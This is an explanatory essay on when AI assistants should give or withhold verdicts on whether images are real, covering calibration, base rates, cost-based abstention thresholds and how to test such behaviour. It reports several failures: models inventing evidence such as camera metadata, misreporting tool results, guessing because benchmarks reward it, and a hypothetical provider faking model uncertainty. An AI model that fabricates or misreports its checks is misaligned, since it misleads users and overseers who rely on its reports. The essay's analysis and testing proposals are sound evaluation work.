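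The approach also depends on users following the clues, and few seem to. The Decoder reports that in a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to its sources, versus 19% for search engines. The gap is partly because fewer people get news from chatbots. Those who did click were more likely than users of search engines or social media to be checking a fact or a source, so good links would help the people who most want to verify an answer.

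X has taken the most permissive approach. Grok answers in public, where anyone can object, and Elon Musk has encouraged people to use it for verification. The fake airport video shows how correction can work. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of when it was first seen, and cited it 67 times to reject the video. DFRLab found that Grok's answers became more accurate, though some still called the footage real.

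Most of Grok's mistakes get no such attention. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no responses, so few people could have noticed an error. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were also no more likely to receive a helpful Community Note. Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, the system that corrects it. Indicator describes a study in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Other changes on X could have contributed. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes but did not claim that Grok caused it.

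X also has a version of open answering in which people review the AI's work before most readers see it. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write Community Notes, which appear under a post only if contributors with different viewpoints rate them helpful. By early January 2026, AI systems were writing about 18% of the notes that passed. In a three-month field test, according to an abstract reproduced by Human Progress, one such system searched the web and X and wrote notes on posts with text, images and video. A wrong verdict from such a system is less likely to reach the public than a wrong reply from Grok. But human raters need time, so a note can't help someone who is deciding whether to share a picture, and nobody will write one about a private phone call.

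## When should an assistant answer, and when should it abstain?

A developer can design an assistant to say whether some pictures are authentic and abstain on others, or to answer one part of a question and leave another open. To choose well, the assistant has to weigh how likely its answer is to be right against the harm a wrong answer would do.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it calls 100 pictures AI-made, with 80% confidence each time. If it is calibrated, about 80 of them are AI-made. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, and people who trust its stated confidence will believe too many of its verdicts.

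An assistant needs more than calibration to be useful. If half of all uploads are fake, an assistant that always answers "50% likely to be fake" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which uploads are fake. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, or it will abstain on pictures it would have judged correctly and answer on ones it misjudges.

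Abstaining helps a detector more when its confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) describes a deepfake detector called DISCERN, whose confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points on a standard set of celebrity deepfakes. When DISCERN could abstain on 10% of the videos, its AUC on the rest rose from 0.957 to 0.979. Another detector that could also abstain on 10% improved only from 0.951 to 0.958, because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. According to *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), few deepfake studies check whether a detector is least certain about the images it gets wrong.

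### How the share of fakes changes the answer

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. Claude talks to so many people that its way of answering a message works as a policy for everyone who sends it.

The same exercise shows why a detector's result means little without the base rate, which is the share of submitted pictures that are fake. Suppose 1,000 people each upload a picture, and the assistant's detector catches 75% of fakes and wrongly flags 13% of real pictures. These numbers are illustrative, although the five detectors in NewsGuard's audit did wrongly flag about 13% of authentic war images.

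If 100 of the 1,000 pictures are fake, the detector flags 75 of them and 117 of the 900 real ones. A flagged picture then has a 39% chance of being fake, so most people who receive a warning have uploaded a real picture. If 500 are fake, the detector, with the same error rates, flags 375 fakes and 65 real pictures, and the chance rises to 85%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of real pictures it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged picture is fake is

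*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this formula to the illustration and to rates from two published tests. Kim and colleagues tested models on portraits, and Deshmukh and colleagues used 100 images chosen to be difficult.

| System | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged | Chance a flagged picture is fake, if 10% are | Chance a flagged picture is fake, if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
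| Illustration | 75% | 13% | 39% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 23% | 33% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87% | 1.5% | 86% | 98% |
| Reality Defender, difficult images | 84% | 9.5% | 49% | 90% |
| Gemini, difficult images | 52% | 4.8% | 55% | 92% |

If only 10% of portraits were fake, a third of Claude Fable 5's "AI" verdicts would be right, compared with 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is higher because it wrongly flagged only one of 66 real portraits. Two more false alarms would have lowered it to 68%, so even a good result on a small test gives only a rough idea of how far to trust a verdict.

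Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. Of Deshmukh and colleagues' 100 images, 79 were fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would have been 79% accurate. The same program would be 10% accurate on a set with 10% fakes.

No company appears to have published the share of fakes among the pictures people ask its assistant about, and that share probably varies with the kind of picture. A picture from a news agency's website is much less likely to be fabricated than one from a stranger asking for money, and people may be most likely to ask about pictures that already look odd. An assistant should therefore consider the source before it interprets a detector's result.

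### What a missing watermark is worth

The same arithmetic shows how little an assistant learns when it finds no watermark. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pictures are AI-made and 40% of those carry a mark that the assistant's tool can read. The tool finds 200 marks. Of the 800 pictures left, 300 are AI-made, so the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the tool reads only one company's marks and they appear on 10% of the AI-made pictures, the chance falls only to 47%.

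Finding a mark is far more informative than finding none. If the tool wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures, it would raise less than one false alarm on average among the 500 real ones, and more than 99% of reported marks would be correct. That share depends on how many of the pictures are AI-made. If only ten of the 1,000 were, the tool would find about four real marks and raise about one false alarm, so about one report in five would be wrong.

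### A rule for abstaining

The standard rule for deciding when to abstain dates from 1970 and bears the name of C. K. Chow. It compares the expected cost of each possible answer. Let *p* be the probability that a picture is fake. If the assistant says "fake", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the error is a false dismissal. If it says "real", it is wrong with probability *p*, and the error is a false endorsement. The expected costs are:

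- saying "fake": (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false dismissal
- saying "real": *p* × the cost of a false endorsement
- abstaining: the cost of leaving the user without a verdict

If *p* is the probability that the item is fake, saying "fake" is better than abstaining only when (1 − *p*) × the loss from a false dismissal is less than the loss from abstaining. The assistant should therefore say "fake" only if *p* is above 1 − (loss from abstaining / loss from a false dismissal). Similarly, it should say "real" only if *p* is below (loss from abstaining / loss from a false endorsement). Between the two thresholds, it should abstain.

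Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to abstaining, 10 to a false dismissal and 5 to a false endorsement. The upper threshold is then 1 − 1/10, or 0.9, and the lower one is 1/5, or 0.2. The units don't matter, because multiplying all three losses by the same number doesn't change the thresholds.

With these penalties, the assistant should abstain on a picture that the illustrative detector has flagged, whether the chance that it is fake is 39% or 85%. It should also abstain when a missing watermark leaves a 37.5% chance that AI made the picture. A reported watermark usually raises the probability that AI made or edited the picture above 90%, so the assistant can say that it did.

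If abstaining is bad enough, the thresholds cross and the assistant should always give a verdict. When the two errors are equally bad, this happens once abstaining is half as bad as an error, so an assistant that always gives a verdict is acting as if abstaining were at least that bad.

The rule also shows why a good model can give bad verdicts. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the 19 models in Kim and colleagues' test at telling AI portraits from real ones, but its bias towards answering "AI" meant that its balanced accuracy in the main test was no better than that of people in their twenties. Changing its threshold for answering "AI" would have helped more than improving its ability to tell the portraits apart.

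### A war photo and a suspected scam

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule where the penalty for abstaining can vary from case to case. For authenticity questions, the penalties for the two errors also differ. The table's penalties are illustrative, with abstaining fixed at 1.

| Situation | Cost of a false dismissal | Cost of a false endorsement | Say "fake" above | Say "real" below |
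|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Photo of a killing in a war | 50 | 10 | 98% | 10% |
| Stranger's photo with a request for money | 4 | 50 | 75% | 2% |

For the war photo, calling a real image fake is the worse error, so the assistant should need almost conclusive evidence before doing so. Vouching for a fake is worse in the case of the stranger's photo, so an 85% chance that it is fake would justify a warning, though the same chance would not justify dismissing the war photo.

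Abstaining can do less harm if the assistant still gives useful help. The man with the recording of his daughter's voice, for example, loses very little by not getting a verdict if the assistant tells him to call her. If such advice halves the harm of abstaining, the thresholds for the stranger's photo move to 87.5% and 1%, and the assistant should abstain more often than one that can only reply "I can't help with that."

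An assistant can also hedge, for example by saying that a photo is "probably" fake. This is sensible in a private conversation about a scam, where the person who reads the hedge is the one who will act on it. Hedging is riskier under a public post, because people who quote a verdict often leave out the "probably". For a public reply about a war photo, the developer should assume that readers will treat a hedged verdict as a firm one, and apply the same threshold to both.

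### Who should set the costs?

The user knows best how a mistake would harm them, and an assistant can ask, for example, whether they are about to send money. But the user may not care about the people in the picture. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph of a massacre would accept a high risk of wrongly dismissing it as fake, because the error would harm other people. Users should therefore be able to decide how much weight the assistant gives to harms they would suffer themselves, such as paying for a laptop that doesn't exist, but not to harms that witnesses and victims would suffer.

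The developer has to decide how much weight to give the harm from a wrong verdict and the harm from abstaining, and it has interests of its own. A company is more likely to face complaints over a wrong verdict than over a refusal, so it may give too little weight to the harm from abstaining. The harms Anthropic wants Claude to weigh include reputational, legal and political harms to Anthropic itself, although it also tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help.

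A company could also abuse the option to abstain. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender that hides discrimination by labelling applicants from certain groups "uncertain" instead of rejecting them. The paper shows that a dishonest provider can lower a model's confidence on chosen cases without changing the answers it favours. It also shows that an auditor can detect this, because the model becomes less confident than its accuracy justifies. A company could similarly make its assistant say it is unsure about every photograph that embarrasses a particular government.

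Developers should publish the default weight they give each type of error, or at least their ranking of the errors, and let outsiders compare how often the assistant abstains on different subjects. They should also consult people harmed by mistakes, including photojournalists, fact-checkers and groups such as WITNESS.

### From the rule to a reply

An assistant should apply the rule separately to each of the three questions. The evidence is often strong on one and weak on another, and a single verdict of "real" or "fake" would hide that difference. For the Glasgow video, a matching copy from the publisher settled where the fire was, whether or not anyone could rule out a small edit.

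The reply should cite as evidence only checks that the assistant ran and that returned a result. This can be difficult because software can fail without anyone noticing. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that programs that combine several detectors often record a score of zero when one of them can't open a file, so a technical fault counts as strong evidence that the file is real. In the study's own system, failures had the opposite effect. When four of its five detectors returned nothing and the fifth classified the image as real, the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-made. When none of them returned a score, it gave 99.95%. An assistant should treat a failed check as no evidence and tell the user that it failed.

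An assistant also shouldn't present a detector's raw score as a probability. TruthScan, a commercial detector that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, usually scored fakes higher than real images (AUC 0.92), but at the usual 50% threshold it caught only 35% of the fakes. It wrongly flagged none of the 21 real images. A score of 40% from such a detector might be a strong sign that an image is fake, so a developer needs to work out what each score means for the kinds of pictures its users submit.

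The assistant should name the tool behind any watermark or signed record it reports. If it finds none, it should say so without drawing a conclusion from that. It should link to any earlier copy or report it relies on, so that the user can check the match. If it still can't tell whether the item is authentic, it should say what would settle the question, such as the original file or a second picture from another angle.

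### Three model answers

Suppose someone uploads a picture that seems to show a senator on life support. OpenAI's checking tool finds a watermark. The assistant could reply:

> AI made or edited at least part of this picture. Today, OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's software in the file. The watermark doesn't show how much of the picture is AI, so this could be a real photo that someone edited. I searched and found no reliable reports that the senator is on life support. A statement from the senator's office or doctors would be better evidence of the senator's health than this picture.

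The first sentence is firm because the evidence for it is strong. The reply does not say that the senator is well, since a fake picture of an illness does not show that the person is healthy.

The second upload is a photograph of a burning building, posted 20 minutes earlier. The assistant finds no watermark, no credentials and no earlier copy:

> I can't confirm this photo yet, which is normal for a picture this new. The fire service has reported a fire on the street named in the post, and the shop sign in the photo matches a shop there. Both details fit the caption but don't prove it. I found no earlier copy, no SynthID watermark and no Content Credentials. That doesn't count against the photo, because most genuine new photos have none of these either. The original file or a picture of the same fire from another angle could settle it.

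Here the assistant abstains from a verdict but still gives the user two useful facts. It also avoids GPT-5's mistake of rejecting a photograph because a search found nothing.

In the third case, someone has posted an Associated Press photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia and claimed that it shows Lisbon this week:

> This is a real photo with a false caption. It shows flooding in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024, not Lisbon this week. The Associated Press published it at the time, and I saw no differences between your copy and theirs, linked below, even in the car's number plate. Lisbon may also have flooded this week, but this photo isn't evidence of it. The second link goes to the latest warnings from Portugal's weather service.

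The assistant does not need to run an AI detector, because the agency's copy is better evidence and a detector could only add the risk of a false alarm. The reply also keeps the false caption from discrediting the photograph or reports of any real flood in Lisbon.

### What the companies' own rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to Chow's rule. It tells the assistant to express more uncertainty when it is less sure and when a mistake would do more harm. It also ranks results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

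This ranking supports abstaining when the alternative is a mistake, but an assistant doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be wrong. To decide whether to risk answering, it needs to know how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a ranking doesn't show. The ranking also treats all wrong answers alike, although a false dismissal and a false endorsement can harm different people. And when the guidance discusses the impact of a mistake, it refers to consequences for the user, but a mistake can also affect people who aren't using the assistant, such as the girl whom Grok placed in Iraq.

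Several of OpenAI's other instructions would prevent errors that chatbots have made about pictures. The assistant should leave out inessential details it is unsure of, which would have kept many invented photographers and street names out of answers. The factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so "this is AI, isn't it?" and "is this real?" should get the same verdict. In OpenAI's example of a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the assistant should say that it can't make out the label and ask for the medicine's name. OpenAI counts both a guess and a bare "I can't answer that" as violations.

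OpenAI also tells its models not to express uncertainty as a percentage unless someone asks for one. That is sensible for authenticity verdicts, because people used Hive's 96.9% score as proof that Netanyahu was dead. The assistant still needs a probability to apply the rule, but it can give the user the reasons for its confidence instead of the number.

Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Even when true, "I found no AI watermark" can mislead a user who takes it to mean that the picture is real.

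Anthropic is also stricter about evasion. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", and says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Under these rules, Claude should say plainly that a photograph of a massacre is genuine if the evidence is strong, even if a government denies it. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider harm to people outside the conversation, including how severe, widespread and reversible it is. Its guidance therefore accounts for witnesses and victims more clearly than OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty does, but it doesn't provide thresholds either.

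These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and says that teaching a model to express calibrated uncertainty may need different techniques from teaching it to follow instructions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of test prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. All 596 prompts were text only, so the results don't show how the models behave when someone uploads a photograph.

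According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec. ChatGPT rarely told NewsGuard's testers about one such limit, that it could not detect AI content.

### Can anyone measure these costs?

Nobody can say exactly how many times worse it is to discredit a real photograph of a killing than to leave a user without an answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that people usually don't know how bad each outcome would be, and that Chow's rule also requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

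The assistant needs to know only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it doesn't matter whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Rough estimates of the costs are often enough for the same reason. If a flagged picture has a 39% chance of being fake, abstaining is best if a false endorsement costs more than about 2.6 times as much as abstaining and a false dismissal costs more than about 1.6 times as much, so people who disagree widely about the costs could still agree that the assistant should abstain.

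The assistant should usually report the evidence without giving a verdict when reasonable estimates lead to different answers, or when its verdict changes after it checks the picture again. Some of the models' answers in Kim and colleagues' test changed between runs, so a developer could catch some unreliable verdicts by running the check several times. A stable answer is not enough to justify a verdict, however, because a model can be consistently wrong.

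The alternative in the 2018 paper is to limit how often a system abstains, rather than estimate how bad each outcome would be. That would stop an assistant from avoiding every hard question, but a fixed limit works badly for authenticity questions. On the first day of a war, people may upload thousands of new photographs that nobody can yet verify, and an assistant that had reached its limit would have to guess about the rest.

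Developers also can't avoid judging how much mistakes matter compared with leaving people without help. Having an assistant always answer implies that mistakes matter little, while having it always decline implies that leaving people without help matters little. Writing these judgments down at least lets other people object to them.

### Will people read a careful answer?

Many users want a one-word answer, and few follow a chatbot's links. People also crop screenshots, so anyone who sees only the screenshot may miss a caveat at the end of a long reply.

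The first sentence should therefore be accurate even if the rest is cropped out. For example, the assistant could write "This is a real photo with a false caption" instead of "This photo is real" followed later by a correction about the place. In a public reply under a post, it could give just one sentence and a link, which would be shorter than most of Grok's confident wrong answers about Gaza. The sentence could be "This is a real photo with the wrong location: the Associated Press published it in October 2024 as a photo of Valencia."

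Abstaining is harder to make appealing. "Not confirmed yet" is short, but it gives an impatient reader little reason to stop looking, and experiments on hedged answers suggest that some readers may take it as a hint. If many users then turn to a less careful chatbot, abstaining does more harm than it seems to, and the developer should require somewhat less evidence for a verdict. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with pictures.

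The possibility that a user will go elsewhere does not justify a confident guess about whether a war photo is authentic. The user may still get a wrong answer from another source, but if the assistant abstains, people who want to discredit the photo will have one fewer chatbot to quote.

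## How can this behaviour be tested?

An assistant that abstains at the right moments can score worse on a test than one that guesses. In NewsGuard's test of Sora videos, "I can't tell" counted as a failure, just like "this is real". Chomnalez and Marchl explain that a chatbot that declines has not told the user that the video is AI-generated. This scoring is a reasonable way to measure how often people learn that a video is fake, but it is a poor target for developers because all the videos were fake, so a chatbot could have raised its score by replacing every "I can't tell" with "AI made this".

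### Two assistants, 100 pictures

Suppose two assistants are asked whether each of the same 100 pictures is authentic. Assistant A gives a verdict on all of them and gets 70 right. Assistant B gives a verdict on 40, gets 38 right and abstains on the other 60. Measured over all 100 pictures, A's accuracy is 70% and B's is 38%, but A gave 30 wrong verdicts and B gave only two.

A tester can deduct points for errors. If a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses three and abstaining earns none, A scores 70 − 90 = −20 and B scores 38 − 6 = 32.

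A penalty of 3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%. If an assistant has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is above 0.75. In general, a threshold of *t* corresponds to a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
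| Right, wrong, abstained | 70, 30, 0 | 38, 2, 60 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Plain accuracy | 70% | 38% | 0% |
| Score, penalty 1 (50% threshold) | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Score, penalty 3 (75% threshold) | −20 | 32 | 0 |
| Score, penalty 9 (90% threshold) | −200 | 20 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 30% | 5% | None to measure |

B scores higher than A when the penalty for a wrong verdict is more than about 1.14 points, so a tester would prefer B even if they penalised errors only slightly more than they rewarded right answers.

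An assistant that always declines helps nobody, but its score of zero is higher than A's when the penalty is 3. A test should therefore also report coverage, the share of items on which the assistant gives a verdict, and selective risk, the error rate among those verdicts. B's selective risk is 5% at 40% coverage, and A's is 30% at full coverage.

A single penalty treats false dismissals and false endorsements alike, but the costs in Chow's rule provide a way to penalise them separately. In the first example in the previous section, abstaining cost 1, a false dismissal 10 and a false endorsement 5. Subtracting each cost from 1 gives a score of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for abstaining, −9 for a false dismissal and −4 for a false endorsement. If A's 30 errors were 10 false dismissals and 20 false endorsements, it would score −100. If they were 20 false dismissals and 10 false endorsements, it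 would score −150.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare AI models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores nothing. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They show that under this kind of marking, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Guessing has an even higher expected score when the choice is between "real" and "fake", because a coin toss is right half the time.

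In one review of ten widely used AI tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same problem in four common tests, and warns that it gets worse when developers also use such a test for training, because the model then learns to give an answer whether or not it is correct. Searching the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing, as often happens with a new photograph from a war.

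Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the question. (For a 75% threshold, their examples give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They also want the major tests to adopt this rule, because a separate honesty test would have little influence if every other test rewarded guessing. *Nature* published a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

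Stating the rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier case study in which four leading models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have. Like Assistant A, they answered too often given the penalty for wrong answers.

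According to the same paper, merely offering the words "I abstain" as a possible reply can make a model abstain more, whatever the threshold. A rise in abstention may therefore show only that the model responds to the wording. Testers should change the wording and the threshold separately. They should also ask each question without any stated rule, because people who upload a photograph do not mention a penalty for mistakes.

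### Abstaining on the right questions

Assistant B's score does not show whether it abstained on the right pictures. Perhaps 50 of its 60 abstentions were on photographs it could have traced with one search. To measure this, the test needs to include some items that an assistant can settle with the available evidence and some that it can't.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for text. It combines 20 sets of questions, mixing answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The test measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified.

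The 20 models' precision was generally high, but their recall varied from near zero on one set of medical questions to near perfect on one set of questions nobody can answer. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still fail to tell the user.

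AbstentionBench tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but its method is still useful. In its tests, models abstained more when given a carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so testing a model without one may underestimate how often a well-configured assistant would abstain.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) created unanswerable items in another way, by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly every time. It then checked whether the model abstained. A tester could do something similar with photographs. If an assistant correctly traces a picture to a news agency's page, the tester can block that page and every other copy, then ask again. The assistant should now confirm less than before. If it gives the same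 date and place with the same confidence, it may be remembering the picture from training or guessing. The tester can tell these apart by using unpublished photographs.

### Scoring confidence

Two assistants may judge pictures equally well but differ in how readily they answer. A risk–coverage curve separates these two traits. The tester ranks an assistant's verdicts from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The curve plots the error rate against coverage, the share of verdicts included, and a lower curve is better.

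Suppose Assistant A also states its confidence, and only one of its 40 most confident verdicts is wrong. Its error rate on those verdicts, called its selective risk at 40% coverage, is 2.5%, half of B's. A is the better judge of pictures, and its developer could fix much of the problem by making it abstain when its confidence is low. If A's errors were spread evenly across confidence levels, about 12 of those 40 verdicts would be wrong, and abstaining below a confidence threshold would not lower its error rate.

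The curve depends only on the order of the verdicts, so an assistant that claims 99% confidence when it should claim 70% can still have a good curve. The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, tests the probabilities themselves. If *p* is the probability that the assistant gives for a picture being fake, and *y* is 1 if the picture is fake and 0 if it is real, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all pictures. A lower score is better. If the assistant gives a picture a 90% chance of being fake, the squared error is 0.01 if the picture is fake and 0.81 if it is real.

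If A states 95% confidence in every verdict, its Brier score is about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50%" every time. If B states 95% confidence in its 40 verdicts and 50% for the rest, it scores about 0.17.

When fakes are rare, an assistant can get a low Brier score without being able to detect them. If 10% of the pictures are fake, an assistant that always answers "10% likely to be fake" scores 0.09. Testers should therefore publish the score that such a constant answer would get on the same pictures.

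### Turning a worded answer into a probability

Assistants usually answer in words, not percentages. A tester could ask for a percentage after the reply, but the number may not match the impression the reply gave.

To estimate *p*, the tester can show the reply, without the picture, to a group of readers, ask what probability of the picture being fake the wording implies, and average their answers. Readers will disagree about words like "likely", so the tester should publish the range as well as the average. The tester can also collect every reply that uses a particular phrase and count how often the verdict was right. If "probably AI-made" is right 60% of the time and readers take it to mean 80%, the developer should change the wording or use the phrase less often.

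Asking the same question 20 times and counting the "fake" verdicts would measure the assistant's consistency instead.

A large test produces too many replies for people to read them all, so researchers often have another AI model sort them into verdicts and abstentions. In AbstentionBench, the grading model agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is too low for an assistant like B, which made two errors in 100 replies. A grader that misread 12 of those replies could add several errors or hide both. People should read every reply that the grader marks as wrong, and a random sample of the others. For a narrower task, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids the problem by training a model to abstain with one fixed phrase, which a simple program can find. But a fixed phrase would often help users less than an explanation of what the assistant found.

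### What the test set should contain

A tester can make five versions of the same photograph, so that an assistant can't score well by associating certain subjects with fakes.

| Version | A good answer | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph, true caption | Confirms the event if there is enough evidence, otherwise abstains | False dismissal |
| AI-made picture of a similar scene | Identifies it as AI-made, or abstains | False endorsement |
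| Light edit, such as better lighting | Accepts the scene and mentions any edit it can establish | False dismissal because of a harmless edit |
| Edit that changes the meaning | Identifies the change and links to the original | Vouching for the edit, or rejecting the whole scene |
| Genuine photograph, false caption | Accepts the photograph and corrects the caption | Repeating the caption, or calling the photograph fake |

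The tester should separately grade what each reply says about whether the material is AI-generated, whether it has been altered, and whether it records the claimed event. Otherwise, "this is real" could be marked correct for a real photograph with a false caption.

A test with five versions of each of 300 original photographs has 1,500 items. If an assistant dismisses none of the 300 genuine photographs with true captions, it probably dismisses fewer than 1% of photographs like these. If the test had only 30 such photographs and the assistant dismissed none, the tester could conclude only that the rate is probably below 10%.

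The tester should also prepare each item as an original file and as a screenshot, since some chatbots in the Tow Center's test gave different verdicts on the two. The tester should ask about each version with a neutral question ("is this real?") and two leading ones ("this is AI, isn't it?" and "this is real, isn't it?"). Testing every combination takes 9,000 prompts per assistant, but the tester could instead assign one combination of format and question to each item at random and still estimate the average effects of format and wording.

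Confirming that the genuine items are authentic takes care. *TRIED*, a WITNESS report (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), describes a video of a speech by a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate that experts confirmed was authentic, although the candidate had called it a deepfake. The experts found it hard to produce evidence for their conclusion, because showing that nobody manipulated a video is harder than showing that somebody did. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by taking their own photographs or getting original files directly from photographers.

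Testers could draw AI-made items from a collection of more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files assembled by Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) argues that a few examples from many generators are more useful than millions from a few. Microsoft lists a spring 2026 update and allows the collection to be used only for evaluation. It was made to test detectors, so testers would still have to add captions, questions and news events.

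The photographs also need to come from many places. According to anlen and Wojciak, popular datasets for training deepfake detectors consist largely of white faces, and detectors were more likely to label pictures of people who weren't white as fake. Darker skin and heavy compression together made it harder to check a video of a Ghanaian politician. Detection tools could not process the local language in a Sudanese recording, and loud music hid possible signs of manipulation in a recording attributed to Georgia's president. The testers should publish error rates for each region and language, because an overall average can hide these differences. If four-fifths of the photographs are European and the rest are Sudanese, an assistant that wrongly dismisses 1% of the European ones and 6% of the Sudanese ones has an average error rate of 2%.

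Some tests should use several messages in the same chat. Lead Stories' method is to upload a real file and then an AI-made one, then repeat the test in reverse order. This would catch an assistant that reuses its first result. The tester can also reply "are you sure?" to both correct and incorrect verdicts. A good assistant should correct its wrong verdicts more often than it abandons its correct ones.

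### Did the assistant do what it claims?

An assistant can reach the right verdict but invent the evidence for it. Testers can catch this by comparing the reply with a log of the tools the assistant called. If the assistant claims to have run a reverse image search and the log shows none, the tester should record the search as invented, even if the verdict is right.

As well as checking the log, the tester should compare the result that the tool returned with the assistant's answer, because an assistant can call a tool and misreport the result, as Gemini may have done in the fault that Lead Stories found. The tester should also open each link to see whether it leads to the same picture.

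A tester can catch some invented claims without a log by giving the assistant a screenshot of a photograph. The screenshot doesn't carry the original's camera metadata, so an assistant that describes that metadata has made it up, as Copilot did in the Tow Center's test. A tester who controls the tools can also make one fail, then check whether the assistant reports the failure and gives the same verdict it would have given without that tool.

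### Do users end up with truer beliefs?

A test of accuracy would miss the harm done by a true but misleading reply, such as "I found no AI watermark" about a fabricated picture.

Researchers could show people a post and randomly assign them to see it alone, with the assistant's full reply, or with only the reply's first sentence, as in a cropped screenshot. Each person would estimate the chance that AI made the picture, that someone altered it, and that it shows the claimed event. Researchers could then check whether the reply lowered the Brier score of these estimates, which would mean it made them more accurate. DeVerna and colleagues and He and colleagues used a similar approach for news headlines.

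The researchers should also ask people whether they believe the event itself happened. A reply that exposed the fabricated funeral picture from Minab would mislead many readers if it also convinced them that the strike on the school was invented.

A fair test should also compare the assistant with what people would use without it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) compared popular chatbots with search engines on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used written claims, but the same comparison would work for pictures. An assistant with a 10% error rate could still improve people's beliefs if their usual search left more of them misinformed.

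### How two existing benchmarks compare

TRIED is a checklist for people who build and choose AI detectors. It covers performance on real-world material, clear explanations, access, fairness, upkeep, and use alongside other verification methods. It draws on the work of WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has connected fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts since 2023.

It is strong in areas that laboratory tests often neglect, such as whether a tool works on compressed files and noisy recordings, whether outsiders from different regions have tested it, and whether the developer will withdraw it once updates stop. It also recommends comparing how well people do with the tool's help with how well the tool does alone, which comes close to testing users' beliefs.

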